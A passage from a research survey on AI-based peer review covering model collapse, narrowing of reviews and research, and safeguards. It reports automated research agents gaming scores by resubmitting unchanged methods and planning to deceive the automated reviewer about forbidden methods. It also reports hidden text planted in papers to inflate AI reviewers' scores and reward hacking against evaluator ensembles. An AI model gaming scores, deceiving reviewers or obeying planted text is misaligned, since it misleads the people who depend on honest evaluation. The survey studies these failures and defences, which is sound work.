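Anthropic's agents provide the best evidence of deliberate cheating. A monitoring system read the full record of each of the 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second pass confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by luck. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting this way deliberately exploits the noise in the score, as best-of-n selection does by accident. One rerun reached the top three for its problem, though its method was already good.

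Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight involved an agent trying to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each proposal. Some cases fell into more than one group. When agents tried to mislead the reviewer, their reasoning included plans to present forbidden methods as acceptable ones, which is intentional deception in the ordinary sense, whether or not language models have an inner life. None of these attempts reached the top three.

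This deception appeared in around 1% of methods. The agents had not learned it by training against the reviewer, because their weights never changed. They started each attempt in a fresh session with only a file of notes and the shared results. At that rate, the handful of runs that Kirgis and colleagues examined could easily have included no deception.

The true rate may be higher, since the 39 cases are only those the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could tamper with the scoring, overfit the hidden tests or report only its best runs.

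## What happens when reviewers are trained on AI-written reviews?

An automated reviewer can drift because of its training data, even if the papers it reviews stay the same. Developers train reviewer models on ICLR's published reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model trained on 112,743 reviews from the 2018 to 2025 conferences. Some of those reviews may have been written with AI help. If Pangram's estimate for ICLR 2026 is right, language models largely wrote about a fifth of that year's reviews. A reviewer trained on the 2026 reviews would partly learn to imitate earlier automated reviewers, and its own reviews could end up in the training data for the next one.

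### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which can happen when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last. The models first lose rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

A toy case shows the basic mechanism. Suppose that reviewers' ratings follow a normal distribution. Draw n ratings, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n ratings from the fit, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The ratings lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is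 Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also derive for their more general setup. After k generations,

expected variance = ((n − 1)/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so about 61% remains after 50 generations, compared with 99.5% when n = 10,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero eventually. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this usually shrinks it. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. With n = 100, a typical run has only about 60% of its variance left after 50 generations, although a few runs with large increases keep the average at 100%. The time to collapse grows roughly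 in proportion to n, so collapse from sampling alone would be very slow with a large set of reviews.

Rare criticisms are more likely to disappear. Suppose a criticism appears λ times in the original reviews, and each generation of reviewers repeats criticisms at the rate they appeared in its training data. Suresh and colleagues prove a bound for words in a text which, applied to reviews, gives the criticism at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. Over ten generations, a criticism that appeared 100 times has a better than 99.9% chance of surviving, but the bound guarantees only a 39% chance for one that appeared five times.

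### Keeping the real data

In the toy case, every generation discards the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the original data stay in the training set. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write new stories, and used those to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories grew with each generation. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set doesn't explain this, because models trained on an equally large set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

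Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation i supplies a fraction 1/i of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow.

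Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a test with an image model trained on faces. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. AI reviewers trained this way might similarly stop raising unusual but valid objections, and average scores would barely change.

Turgeman and Tirer study a case closer to a conference, where new real data arrive mixed with generated data and nobody can tell them apart. In their normal-distribution model, the fit eventually approaches the truth with any fixed share of real data, but the speed depends on that share. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. At 90% generated data, halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of twice as much, and at 99% it takes about 10^15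 times as much.

A fifth of ICLR reviews is well below half, which is mildly reassuring, but other theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even if accumulating generated data prevents collapse, the final model can be worse than one trained on real data alone.

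Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to rapid, severe failure. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data after each generation. They still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat.

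### Training a reviewer on its predecessor's reviews

Ho and colleagues tested the loop on peer review. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then used this model to review ICLR 2024 papers. Next, they trained four copies of it further on equal numbers of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were generated and the rest were official. Each copy then reviewed the same 2,000 papers three times, and none of these papers had been used in any round of training.

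They measured the variety of the ratings by their entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of reviews that give a particular rating. Entropy is zero if every paper gets the same rating. A value of 2.31 corresponds to using about five ratings equally often, and 2.14 to using about 4.4. To compare the written reviews, the researchers used a separate model that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

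| Measure | No generated reviews | 33% generated | 100% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating entropy | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Reviews with a rating of 3 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Reviews with a rating of 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Average distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.579 |

Between the first and last columns, the distance between reviews of the same paper fell by about 11%, and the spread across papers fell by about 5%. The ratings moved from 3 (a rejection) toward 6 (just above the acceptance threshold).

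### How much judgment was lost?

Ho and colleagues call this "scientific-judgment collapse", but the models' ratings stayed almost as close to the official ones as before. The share that matched an official rating fell from 74.55% to 72.53%, a difference of about 40 papers in 2,000, and the average distance from the mean official rating rose from 1.146 points to 1.152.

The change is larger at the low end of the scale than these averages suggest. A rating counts as a match if it equals any one of a paper's official ratings, so a model that mostly gives 5s and 6s can match often. When an official reviewer had given a 3, the model trained without generated reviews also gave a 3 in 36.0% of cases and a 5 or 6 in 54.7%. The model trained only on generated reviews gave a 3 in 21.8% of cases and a 5 or 6 in 68.5%. It was noticeably more lenient toward weak papers, a fault many general-purpose models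 already have.

Most of the narrowing had already appeared when a third of the training reviews were generated. Rating entropy was slightly higher at 100% than at 33%, and more than four-fifths of the loss of variety across papers had occurred at 33%. Only the distance between reviews of the same paper fell steadily as the share increased. Even a modest share of generated reviews may therefore matter, but the uneven pattern also makes it less certain that they caused the whole change in ratings. The researchers repeated the reviewing three times, which does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

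Another of their models, trained on official reviews from 2018 to 2025, had a rating entropy of 2.13, about the same as the model trained on 33% generated reviews. Its training data may have included some AI-written reviews, but the choice of papers and the training schedule also differed. This is a further reason for caution, because ordinary training decisions might affect the spread of ratings as much as a round of generated reviews does.

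The losses in the written reviews are better evidence of narrowing, though not necessarily of worse reviewing. Ho and colleagues note that their distance measure may pick up style as well as substance, and that varied judgments can be wrong. The loss looks real in one example they give, about a paper on video generation. The model trained on official reviews produced requests for comparisons with newer methods and a discussion of limitations, while the model trained on generated reviews repeatedly produced the criticism that the results were "not convincing enough". This is a single example they chose, so it can't show how often valid criticisms disappeared.

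### Why the reviews narrowed

The sampling error in the toy case is probably too small to explain these results. A year of ICLR reviews includes thousands of texts, so one generation should lose far less than 1% of the variance to sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error that don't disappear with more data. A model may be unable to represent the original distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit.

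The settings that control how a model chooses words can also reduce variety directly. Ho and colleagues report settings that favour likely words and exclude the least likely ones. If they used the same settings to write the training reviews, those reviews were already less varied than what the first reviewer could have written. In the experiments with children's stories, stronger settings of this kind made the damage grow faster.

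Because the total number of reviews was fixed, every generated review replaced an official one. The model trained only on generated reviews therefore had no official 2024 reviews to learn from, and part of the difference could come from lacking that fresh data rather than from training on generated reviews. Adding generated reviews to a constant number of official ones would separate the two effects, and it would also be closer to what happens when published reviews accumulate.

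### A second round

Ho and colleagues then trained another generation, starting from either the model with no generated reviews in its history or the one with 33%. Each starting model wrote the generated reviews for its own successors.

When the new round of training used only official reviews, the earlier exposure to AI-written reviews did little harm. Reviews of the same paper were almost equally varied in both groups, and variety across papers was slightly higher after the earlier exposure. One round of official reviews apparently undid most of the narrowing, at least after a 33% mixture. The team also partly restored variety without retraining by steering the model's internal activations.

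The two groups differed once the training data included generated reviews again. With 33%, 66% and 100% generated reviews in the new round, the distance between reviews of the same paper was 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% lower in the group with earlier exposure. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure makes a model more susceptible to narrowing. A simpler possibility is that the models in this group learned from narrower reviews, because the model that wrote those reviews was already producing less varied ones. Training both groups on the same generated reviews would show whether susceptibility contributes to the difference.

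### Would the same happen to frontier models?

The experiment covers one small model and two rounds of training on generated reviews, so it can't show how far the narrowing would go. The most capable commercial models also learn differently. Peer reviews are probably a tiny fraction of their training text, and later training shapes how they respond to a request for a review, so AI-written reviews might have almost no effect on their judgment. A direct test would train otherwise identical models at several sizes, with official reviews, generated reviews or no reviews in their training text, to see whether any effect grows or fades with scale.

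The generated reviews should also come from the models that people use. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the Llama model, before any training on reviews, had a rating entropy of only 1.53 and a distance of 0.075 between reviews of the same paper. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 1.94 and 0.048. Even the reviewer trained only on generated reviews was more varied than either of these. Training on reviews pasted from commercial chatbots could therefore make a reviewer's output less varied than training on the reviews in this experiment did.

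However, the comparison may depend on how diversity is measured. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which presents a review system of several cooperating agents, reports the opposite ranking. On its own scale of review diversity, models trained specifically for reviewing scored 0.01 to 0.02, other automated systems up to 0.31, and human committees 0.43. A larger study would need more than one measure of diversity.

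It would also need a realistic mixture of sources, because future models will learn from reviews by several companies' models, human reviews, and AI-written reviews that people have corrected. The corrections could help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on generated data does not cause collapse when an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, checks the data. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it hasn't checked it.

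More rounds of training would show whether the losses level off or continue. Variety alone is a poor measure of the damage, though, and testing each generation of reviewers on planted errors, including unusual ones, would be more informative. If later generations missed errors that earlier ones caught, the training would have removed useful criticism as well as variety.

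## Will research as a whole converge on what the reviewer prefers?

Ho and colleagues found that training a reviewer on AI-written reviews can narrow its output. Research can also narrow while the reviewer stays the same, if authors imitate accepted papers and copy the features the reviewer happens to like along with those that make the work good.

### A model of selection and imitation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Papers differ in research quality V (variance 1), in how well they suit the reviewer's preferences B (variance 0.25), and in review noise e (variance 1). The three are independent and follow bell curves. Their sum is the score S, which has a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The conference accepts the top 25% of papers by score.

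The top quarter of a bell curve lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, a figure known as the selection intensity. Accepted papers therefore score 1.27 × 1.5 = 1.91 points above average. Each part of the score contributes in proportion to its variance:

quality: 1.91 × 1/2.25 = 0.85

preference: 1.91 × 0.25/2.25 = 0.21

The other 0.85 points come from noise, which can't be copied. Authors in the next round imitate the accepted papers, and they can copy a style more easily than a good idea or a careful experiment. If they copy all of the style advantage and a tenth of the quality advantage, each round adds 0.21 to the average B and 0.085 to the average V. Average scores then rise by about 0.30 points per round, about 70% of which comes from pleasing the reviewer.

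Other copying rates give very different results:

| Style copied | Quality copied | Rise in B per round | Rise in V per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.085 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.42 |

A rise in B does no harm by itself here. If every paper gains the same 0.21 points, the ranking stays the same, and quality does not fall in any row of the table. The rise does harm when authors give up quality to achieve the preferred style, for example by polishing their framing instead of running another experiment. Suppose each point gained in B lowers V by k points. In the second row, V then changes by 0.085 − 0.21k per round, so quality falls if k is greater than about 0.4.

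Imitation can also reduce variety. If each author copies the style of one randomly chosen accepted paper, and nobody introduces new styles, the variance of B falls by about 8% in the first round and by about half over ten rounds. The average B rises by about 1.6 points over those rounds instead of 2.1, because less variety is left to select from. If everyone copied the average accepted paper instead, all variety in style would disappear after one round.

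Research will also converge only if the reviewer's preferences last long enough for authors to adapt to them. If each new version of the reviewer had unrelated preferences, successive versions would push papers in different directions. The two Claude versions that Guo compared ranked papers similarly, so some preferences probably persist from one version to the next.

### How alike are AI reviews?

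Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by turning each one into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers Ho and colleagues also used, and calculating the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

At ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference appeared in all 21 subject areas, but it is small. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews only about 58% of the time. Part of the difference may also come from the use of a classifier to choose the AI-generated group, since a classifier that detects the typical style of a language model will select reviews that share that style.

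The gap was much larger in a simulation, where Baumann and colleagues had their own reviewer agents review 60 papers.

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Reviews of different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |

The agents often reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

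Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that these results partly reflect their set-up, which used two models with one fixed prompt. The comparison across papers also sets one model against many people, and a single person who reviewed 60 papers would repeat favourite phrases too. But if a conference gave every paper to one model, that model's habits would replace those of many people.

### Similar prose and similar ideas

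Embeddings reflect both content and wording, so two reviews can look similar because they share a style, even if they raise different objections, and can look less similar because they word the same objection differently. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, the gap between AI and human reviews grew. Formulaic summaries therefore don't fully explain the gap, but this result doesn't show that the reviews made the same criticisms.

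Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, directly measured how much the criticisms in different reviews of the same paper overlap. A language model listed the separate problems raised in each review, then matched them across reviews. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

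At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews raised about as many problems in both years (7.2 and 7.3 each), but a third review added only 5.46 new problems to the other two in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026. Repeating the analysis with three other language models on a smaller sample also showed a rise, of 7.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Reviews of unrelated papers overlapped by only about 0.4%, so the method does not seem to match generic complaints indiscriminately.

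Among reviews of the same paper in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated or AI-edited text overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews. Similar wording explains little of this, because measured overlap rose by less than one point when a model reworded pairs of older human reviews without changing what they said. The detector is also not simply picking out reviewers who make common criticisms, because reviews with high detector scores did not clearly overlap more before ChatGPT existed.

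AI use only partly explains the increase, since overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways that left no trace in the text, but ICLR also changed its rating scale and reviewing rules between the two years. Gusev makes no causal claim, and reviewers who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

More overlap does not necessarily mean worse reviewing, either, because two careful reviewers should both notice a fatal flaw. A common complaint about peer review is that human reviewers agree too little. An earlier study of journals in the Nature family, which Gusev cites, found that 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched another's. That study measured overlap differently, but an overlap of 21% hardly suggests that independent judgment has disappeared. The clearer loss is that the third review now gives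 authors and area chairs slightly less new information.

The direction of research depends more on what the reviews criticise than on how much they overlap. Gusev cites work by Ghosh and colleagues showing that automated reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in a year. If authors respond by expanding and polishing their appendices, they may document their research better, or they may just spend more time on material that few people read.

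### Do papers become more alike?

Baumann and colleagues found that their automatic rewrites made papers more alike. The average similarity between papers, based on their abstracts and introductions, rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. They describe this as a step toward an "intellectual monoculture".

The result shows that the prose converged, but papers that sound the same can still contain many different ideas. It also doesn't show that the reviewer caused the convergence. GPT models rewrote every paper, so the rewritten versions could have become more alike because they took on GPT's style. A second set of rewrites by the same models, made without a review, would separate the reviewer's effect from the models' effect.

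Outside the laboratory, the effect also depends on whether authors follow AI advice. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, using 31,020 preprints from 150 fields. In 2024, they emailed authors AI-generated feedback on a random half of the preprints and sent none on the rest. Over the next month, the papers with feedback had an average of 0.044 revisions each, compared with 0.039 for the others. That is an increase of about 13%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers.

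The feedback also had a small effect on later writing. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, a detector estimated that models wrote 15.0% of the text in later abstracts by those who received feedback, compared with 14.2% for those who did not. Both effects were clearest for early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, so any convergence might begin with people who have less access to advice from colleagues.

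An unsolicited email is a much weaker incentive than a score that determines whether a paper is accepted, and many recipients may never have opened the email. The experiment therefore probably understates how strongly authors would respond to an official automated reviewer. Wang and colleagues warn that science could become more uniform if many researchers rely on similar models, but they did not test whether the papers that received feedback became more alike.

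### A simulated research community

A simulation can follow the whole loop for longer than any experiment has. *Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SUTO, in which language models play researchers, reviewers and funders over ten simulated years. Each year, researchers without a current project choose one of 53 research directions, then submit a paper on it to a conference, which by default accepts the top 30% of submissions. Three reviewers score each paper based on its title, abstract and topics. Researchers can resubmit rejected papers, and they leave if they run out of money.

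Jin and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of researchers' choices among 53 directions, divided by its maximum so that 1 means all directions are equally popular. In three simulated worlds that started with 5,000 researchers each, this measure stayed between about 0.81 and 0.85, equivalent to 25 to 29 equally popular directions. All 53 directions still had active researchers at the end, although about half the researchers had left.

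This is weak evidence against convergence, because SUTO holds fixed much of what might converge. The researchers choose from real computer science papers posted between 2016 and 2025 instead of writing their own, so no one can adapt a paper's style to the reviewer. The list of directions is also fixed, and the entropy doesn't measure whether the papers within each direction are becoming more alike.

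SUTO also doesn't vary the reviewer model, since every agent in every world runs on Qwen3-32B. Jin and colleagues changed acceptance rates, funding and resubmission rules, and in one experiment they showed reviewers the author's pseudonym and institution, which raised scores slightly. They did not compare an automated reviewer with a human one, or one shared reviewer with several different ones, so SUTO can't show whether the choice of reviewer affects diversity.

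In one of its results, acceptance fell from 48.0% for papers closest to the researcher's recent work to 21.8% for those furthest from it. Yet among accepted papers, the most distant ones received about twice as many citations, an average of 1.98 within three years compared with 0.95. The reviews were anonymous, so the reviewers could not know what an author had worked on before and must have been responding to something else about the papers, such as their topics or how well they fitted the conference. The lower acceptance rate is also not necessarily a penalty for novelty, since a researcher can move to a topic that is new to them but familiar to everyone else.

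The simulation suggests that diversity depends on who can afford to stay in research. Populations made up mostly of researchers who moved into nearby topics stayed more diverse over the decade than populations made up mostly of researchers who made big leaps, because more of those who made big leaps ran out of money. If an automated reviewer made unusual work harder to publish, research could narrow in the same way, even if no one deliberately followed the reviewer's preferences.

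### Different methods from the same model

Researchers who use the same AI models won't necessarily all use the same method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on it 20 times from scratch. Anthropic's Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt and OpenAI's Codex ran 18, while a random sample of 20 human teams averaged 16. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

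Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not settle on a single strategy and that Codex matched the human teams' diversity. The number of models supports this conclusion better than the models' content does. They measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of methodological choices both shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex models and about 0.45 for pairs of human models and pairs of Claude models, so Codex's analyses were more alike than the human ones. The two agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude and 0.45 for Codex).

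Running many models in one project is also different from having many researchers take different approaches. If Claude Code gave every user a similar set of 50 models, each paper would look thorough, but the field as a whole would explore less.

No reviewer scored these analyses, so the experiment can't show how pressure to please one would affect them. It does show that variety in methods doesn't guarantee independent conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that favoured the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of attempts, up from 10%, while its estimates barely changed. Codex's verdicts changed much less. A reviewer that preferred positive findings might have a similar effect on conclusions without making the methods more alike.

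### Why shared errors don't cancel

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because the shared rule's failures are correlated.

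Averaging illustrates the problem. If k reviewers have tastes with a variance of 0.25 each, and any two of those tastes have a correlation of c, the variance of the average taste is

0.25 × (c + (1 − c)/k)

This falls to 0.083 with three reviewers whose tastes are unrelated (c = 0), but stays at 0.25 for any number of reviewers with identical tastes (c = 1). Baumann's argument against replacing human reviewers with models depends on this difference.

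In the worked model, using reviewers with unrelated tastes hardly improves a single round. Reducing the variance of B to 0.083 raises the average quality of accepted papers from 0.85 to 0.88 points above the mean. The benefit is larger over repeated rounds. When reviewers with different tastes judge each paper, a style that pleased one panel doesn't reliably please the next, so authors have less reason to copy it.

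Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics overstate the danger. The paper mainly discusses hiring, where a common fear is that a shared algorithm would shut some people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs, not on how many algorithms employers use. With three candidates, two jobs and randomly generated rankings, each candidate misses out a third of the time whether or not the employers share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, the runner-up at one employer can be hired by the next, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

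The reply works fairly well for conferences that accept a fixed share of papers, but less well for systems that use a fixed cutoff, where Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared algorithm can exclude more people. A resubmitted paper also competes with new papers each year, so one that the shared reviewer dislikes may never be accepted.

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. The first is that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different judgments, and the second is that it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over unfamiliar ones whose quality is uncertain. The second matters particularly in research, where an unusual idea may need only one reviewer willing to take a chance on it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that many different algorithms could be combined into one that does at least as well as using them separately, although they are unsure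 whether this is practical. For reviewing, this would require models that differ in the kinds of paper they favour.

### Human reviewers have preferences too

Human review also favours some kinds of work over others. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. More disruptive papers tended to receive lower scores from both people (a correlation of −0.09) and language models, with the strongest correlation (−0.21) for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Human scores also correlated negatively with a separate measure of novelty (−0.10), but most models' scores correlated slightly positively with it (about 0.04 to 0.10).

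All of these correlations are weak, and disruptive papers may have other features that reviewers mark down, so the correlations don't settle whether people or models are more conservative. Other studies cited in *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models tend to value technical soundness above novelty and may penalise innovative work.

Human reviewers can therefore cause drift too. In the worked model, if they shared a taste with a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.25, complete copying of style would still raise the average B by 0.09 points per round. Researchers followed fashions long before automated review existed. An automated reviewer makes drift worse if its taste is stronger or more uniform than that of the people it replaces, or if authors can discover its taste more easily. The last is the most likely, because authors can test drafts on a model.

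No long-run field data yet show that AI reviewing has lowered the quality of research. Such an effect would be hard to detect, since nobody can observe quality directly and AI-generated reviews have been common for only a few years. A loss of variety would be easier to measure but hard to attribute to AI reviewers. Authors now use the same models to find ideas and write papers, which could make papers more alike even if every reviewer were human. Wang and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that AI tools can improve individual work while reducing variety across a group.

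## Which safeguards reduce gaming and drift, and how can they be tested?

No safeguard can remove gaming entirely, because nobody can observe research quality directly. Some safeguards base part of the verdict on facts that rewording the paper can't change. Others make a reviewer's preferences harder to exploit, or slow the spread of those preferences from one round to the next.

### Checks that wording can't change

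The most direct protection against invented results is to rerun the code, verify the proofs or repeat the experiments. A research system can require a paper to pass such a check before the reviewer's score counts, so that better prose can't make up for a failed check.

Even an imperfect check can help a lot. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, one draft in 1,000 fooled the reviewer, so the expected gain from choosing the best of 1,000 drafts fell from 0.97 to 0.41 standard deviations. A check that removed nine in ten of the flawed drafts would bring the expected gain back up to about 0.88.

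A generator can also game measured results. For example, some of Anthropic's automated researchers resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a higher score by chance.

Each check also covers only part of quality. Rerunning code confirms that it produces the reported numbers but doesn't show whether the comparison was fair or the interpretation right, so it could have missed The AI Scientist's mistake of presenting a worse result as an improvement. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. None of these checks measures importance, and if only checkable work earns high scores, researchers may move toward questions that are easy to check.

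Baumann and colleagues make a similar distinction for conferences. They think AI may suit tasks whose output people can quickly check, such as finding formatting errors and made-up references.

### Planted errors and hidden text

*Beyond Imitation*, a benchmark by Teo, Clanuwat and colleagues, tests whether a review system detects when a paper contradicts itself. A language model mapped the claims and evidence in each of 257 conference papers, and single passages were then rewritten to contradict the original, producing 1,164 altered papers. The map is also used to measure how serious each contradiction is, based on how many steps separate it from one of the paper's main claims.

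The team's own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), makes three passes through each paper, first outlining it, then reading it more closely and critically, and finally writing the review. It caught more than 70% of contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this lead came from the underlying model, because one competing system improved considerably when switched to the same version of Claude.

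Real mistakes were much harder to find than planted ones. On papers withdrawn because of an error, MLR named that error in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. The best results from the three other systems were 9% and 18%. Most of these papers came from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning. Even so, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a reviewer will find real ones.

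Teo and colleagues also inserted hidden text meant to influence automated reviewers into 50 rejected papers. Three of the four systems gave their own scores, and GPT-4.1 estimated a score from the text of every review.

| Review system | Own score, before and after | Score estimated from the review, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | 6.44 → 6.70 | 7.30 → 8.00 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 6.68 → 8.00 | 7.16 → 7.88 |
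| AgentReview | 5.68 → 6.11 | 5.51 → 7.19 |
| LLM-Review | none | 6.88 → 9.30 |

MLR had the smallest average increases, but it did not reliably resist the hidden text. It detected the text in only 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations. Low scores for those papers probably offset increases elsewhere. For example, if the estimated score fell by 4 points on the 8 papers, it must have risen by an average of about 1.6 on the other 42. AgentReview's own scores also changed little, but they nearly always fall between 4 and 6, so the small change is weak evidence of robustness.

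The results suggest one defence, which is to compare each page's image with its text. MLR received both, and a mismatch can reveal hidden text. This doesn't help against presentation-only revisions, because they contain no hidden text.

### Panels of reviewers

A panel of models from different families should dilute the preferences of any one model. How much it helps depends on whether an exploit that works on one member also works on the others. When Yang and colleagues revised papers for one model, that model's scores rose by 1.42 points and other models' scores by 0.88. On a panel of one targeted reviewer and two others, the average would rise by

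(1.42 + 0.88 + 0.88)/3 = 1.06

so three-quarters of the gain would remain. If the other two came from a different company, where the average gain was about 0.57, the panel's average would still rise by 0.85. An author who could test drafts on the whole panel might do better still.

Researchers have tried the same idea in training, using ensembles of reward models that jointly score each answer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and it describes several exploits they failed to prevent. Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion earlier that year, but they used synthetic preference labels, while *Helping or Herding?* used human ones. Ensemble members that share their pretraining may all represent a text in the same misleading way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

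In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, using other models' judgments as the reward instead of the correct answers. A group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the group's reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator. The model had apparently found strategies that earned reward from all the evaluators.

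A panel can also use its lowest score instead of its average. Suppose three reviewers give one draft 8, 8 and 3, and all give another draft 6. The average favours the first draft (6.3 against 6), while the minimum favours the second (6 against 3). Using the minimum protects against an exploit that fools only some of the panel, but it gives every reviewer a veto, which could penalise unusual ideas. It doesn't help if all the reviewers overrate the same feature.

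Giving several copies of one model different roles is a cheaper alternative, but the copies can miss the same errors. Salimi and colleagues found that even a version with only one analyst raised the share of correct rewards from 85% to 90.6%.

### Held-out reviewers and human audits

A held-out reviewer, meaning one not used in training or search, can show whether a gain depends on one reviewer's preferences. If the optimised reviewer's scores rise and the held-out reviewer's don't, the generator has probably learned to exploit the optimised reviewer's preferences. A rise in both scores is harder to interpret, because exploits often carry over from one model to another. The held-out reviewer also stops being an independent check once developers use its scores to choose between systems.

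Human readers are a better check than another model on preferences that language models share. People disagree too much to settle the quality of a single paper, but much of this noise averages out over a sample of papers. Choosing the papers at random also matters, because auditors who read only suspicious papers will mostly find problems they already know how to recognise.

If 5% of the papers that an AI research system selects contain invented results, a random audit of 30 papers would include at least one such paper 79% of the time. If auditors recognised only half of the invented results, they would find at least one in 53% of audits. Auditors should also read extra papers from the top of the ranking, where selection concentrates the reviewer's errors. ICML's hidden markers caught reviewers who used AI, but did not catch papers tuned to score well with AI reviewers.

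### Limits on how hard a generator may optimise

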